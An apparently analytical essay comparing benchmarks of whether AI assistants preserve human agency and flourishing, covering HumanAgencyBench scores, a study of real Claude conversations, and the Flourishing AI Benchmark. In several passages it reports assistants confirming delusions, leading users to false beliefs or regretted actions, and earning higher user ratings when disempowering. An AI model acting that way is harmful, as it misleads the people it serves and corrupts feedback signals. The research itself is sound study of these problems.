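Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to test whether AI assistants leave people in charge. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through action, and chose six behaviours they think support it. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 simulated requests and another scored the replies, deducting points for specified faults. The averages below are out of 100 and cover 25 models from 2025 and earlier.

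| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for the missing information that matters most | 24.2 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1 |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major choice to a user who wants the model to make it | 39.2 |
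| Encourage learning | Guiding a student who has asked not to be told the answer | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser, and explaining why | 33.0 |

Models scored low on encouraging learning. They typically gave the answer even though the user had asked for guidance without it. When users asked models to make an important decision for them, the models usually expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

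Newer models were not consistently better. Four of the latest in the study scored between 62 and 81 on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10. But on maintaining social boundaries, Anthropic's models fell from around 90 for the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12 and 24 for Claude 4. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, averaging 25.

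Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a target, and their study supports the warning. They asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The AI judge agreed more closely with the average, at 0.58, but a judge can match average opinion closely even when people disagree about what supports agency. For example, a lonely user might think an assistant that refuses to be his companion is overruling him for his own good.

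The test also covers only single replies to invented users. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It treats a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly had Claude rate the potential for these harms. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

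Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

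Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message, over 50 or 100 exchanges. A few later wrote that they regretted it and that the message "wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations and had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice seldom return to report it.

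In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs of disempowered actions or value judgements, and those signs often included regret. These findings fit the experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues with simulated users, and suggest that training a model on such ratings alone could make the problem worse.

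The ratings don't prove that users were wrong, however. The study notes that people may have a robust desire to defer, and Sen's account of agency allows for that. A tired parent who lets Claude choose what to cook has lost nothing she cares about. The study's definition permits such deference as long as the result fits her values, which seems right.

For a capability theorist, the more serious gap is that the definition takes a person's options as given. By this definition, a prisoner can be fully empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. One of HearsayBench's scenarios involves a worker in Riyadh whose employer holds her passport. If she had an honest and respectful conversation with Claude, the study would count no disempowerment, even though she would still have hardly any options.

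### Scoring answers against a good life

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, instead ask whether a model's answers promote a good life. Their Flourishing AI Benchmark has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The technology company Gloo directed the research. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of 28 models from mid-2025 or earlier, with 72 out of 100. The researchers' target was 90, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

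About 69 per cent of the benchmark's questions have a fixed right answer, and many come from existing tests in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, which AI judges score on the dimension being tested and on any others it touches. For example, advice on retirement savings can gain or lose points for what it says about family. No one checks whether the advice improved anybody's life, so the benchmark mainly measures knowledge and the apparent quality of advice.

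The choice of dimensions greatly affects the overall score. Six come from work at Harvard by Tyler VanderWeele, who regarded religious community as a path to flourishing but not as a main part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Models scored lowest on faith, averaging 35. The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises low scores heavily, so removing faith, where o3 scored 43, would raise o3's overall score from 72 to 78.

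This is close to an objective-list theory, because a model must do well on every dimension, whatever the user cares about. An atheist who wants help with her pension cannot remove faith from the list. A hedonist would value only happiness for its own sake, and the other six dimensions as means to it.

The other tests assume less about what makes a life good, but none is neutral. HearsayBench counts arrest, violence and exclusion as harms, though it does not rank ways of living, and its social safety score favours resisting injustice over adapting to it. Tests of skill after AI use assume that it matters what a person can do alone. *Who's in Charge?* judges a person's actions by her own deeper values, as an informed desire theory would, and also requires that her beliefs be true. HumanAgencyBench favours a person's control over her life even where an expert might choose better for her.

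These assumptions can lead to opposite scores for the same answer. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to leave her job and says she will do whatever it recommends. If it tells her only she can decide, HumanAgencyBench would probably score it well for deferring. The Flourishing AI Benchmark gives its minimum score to an answer that is useless because it defers, and its judges also assess whether a response is actionable. An assistant could probably do reasonably well on both by working out with her how long her savings would last and what other jobs she could get, then leaving the decision to her.
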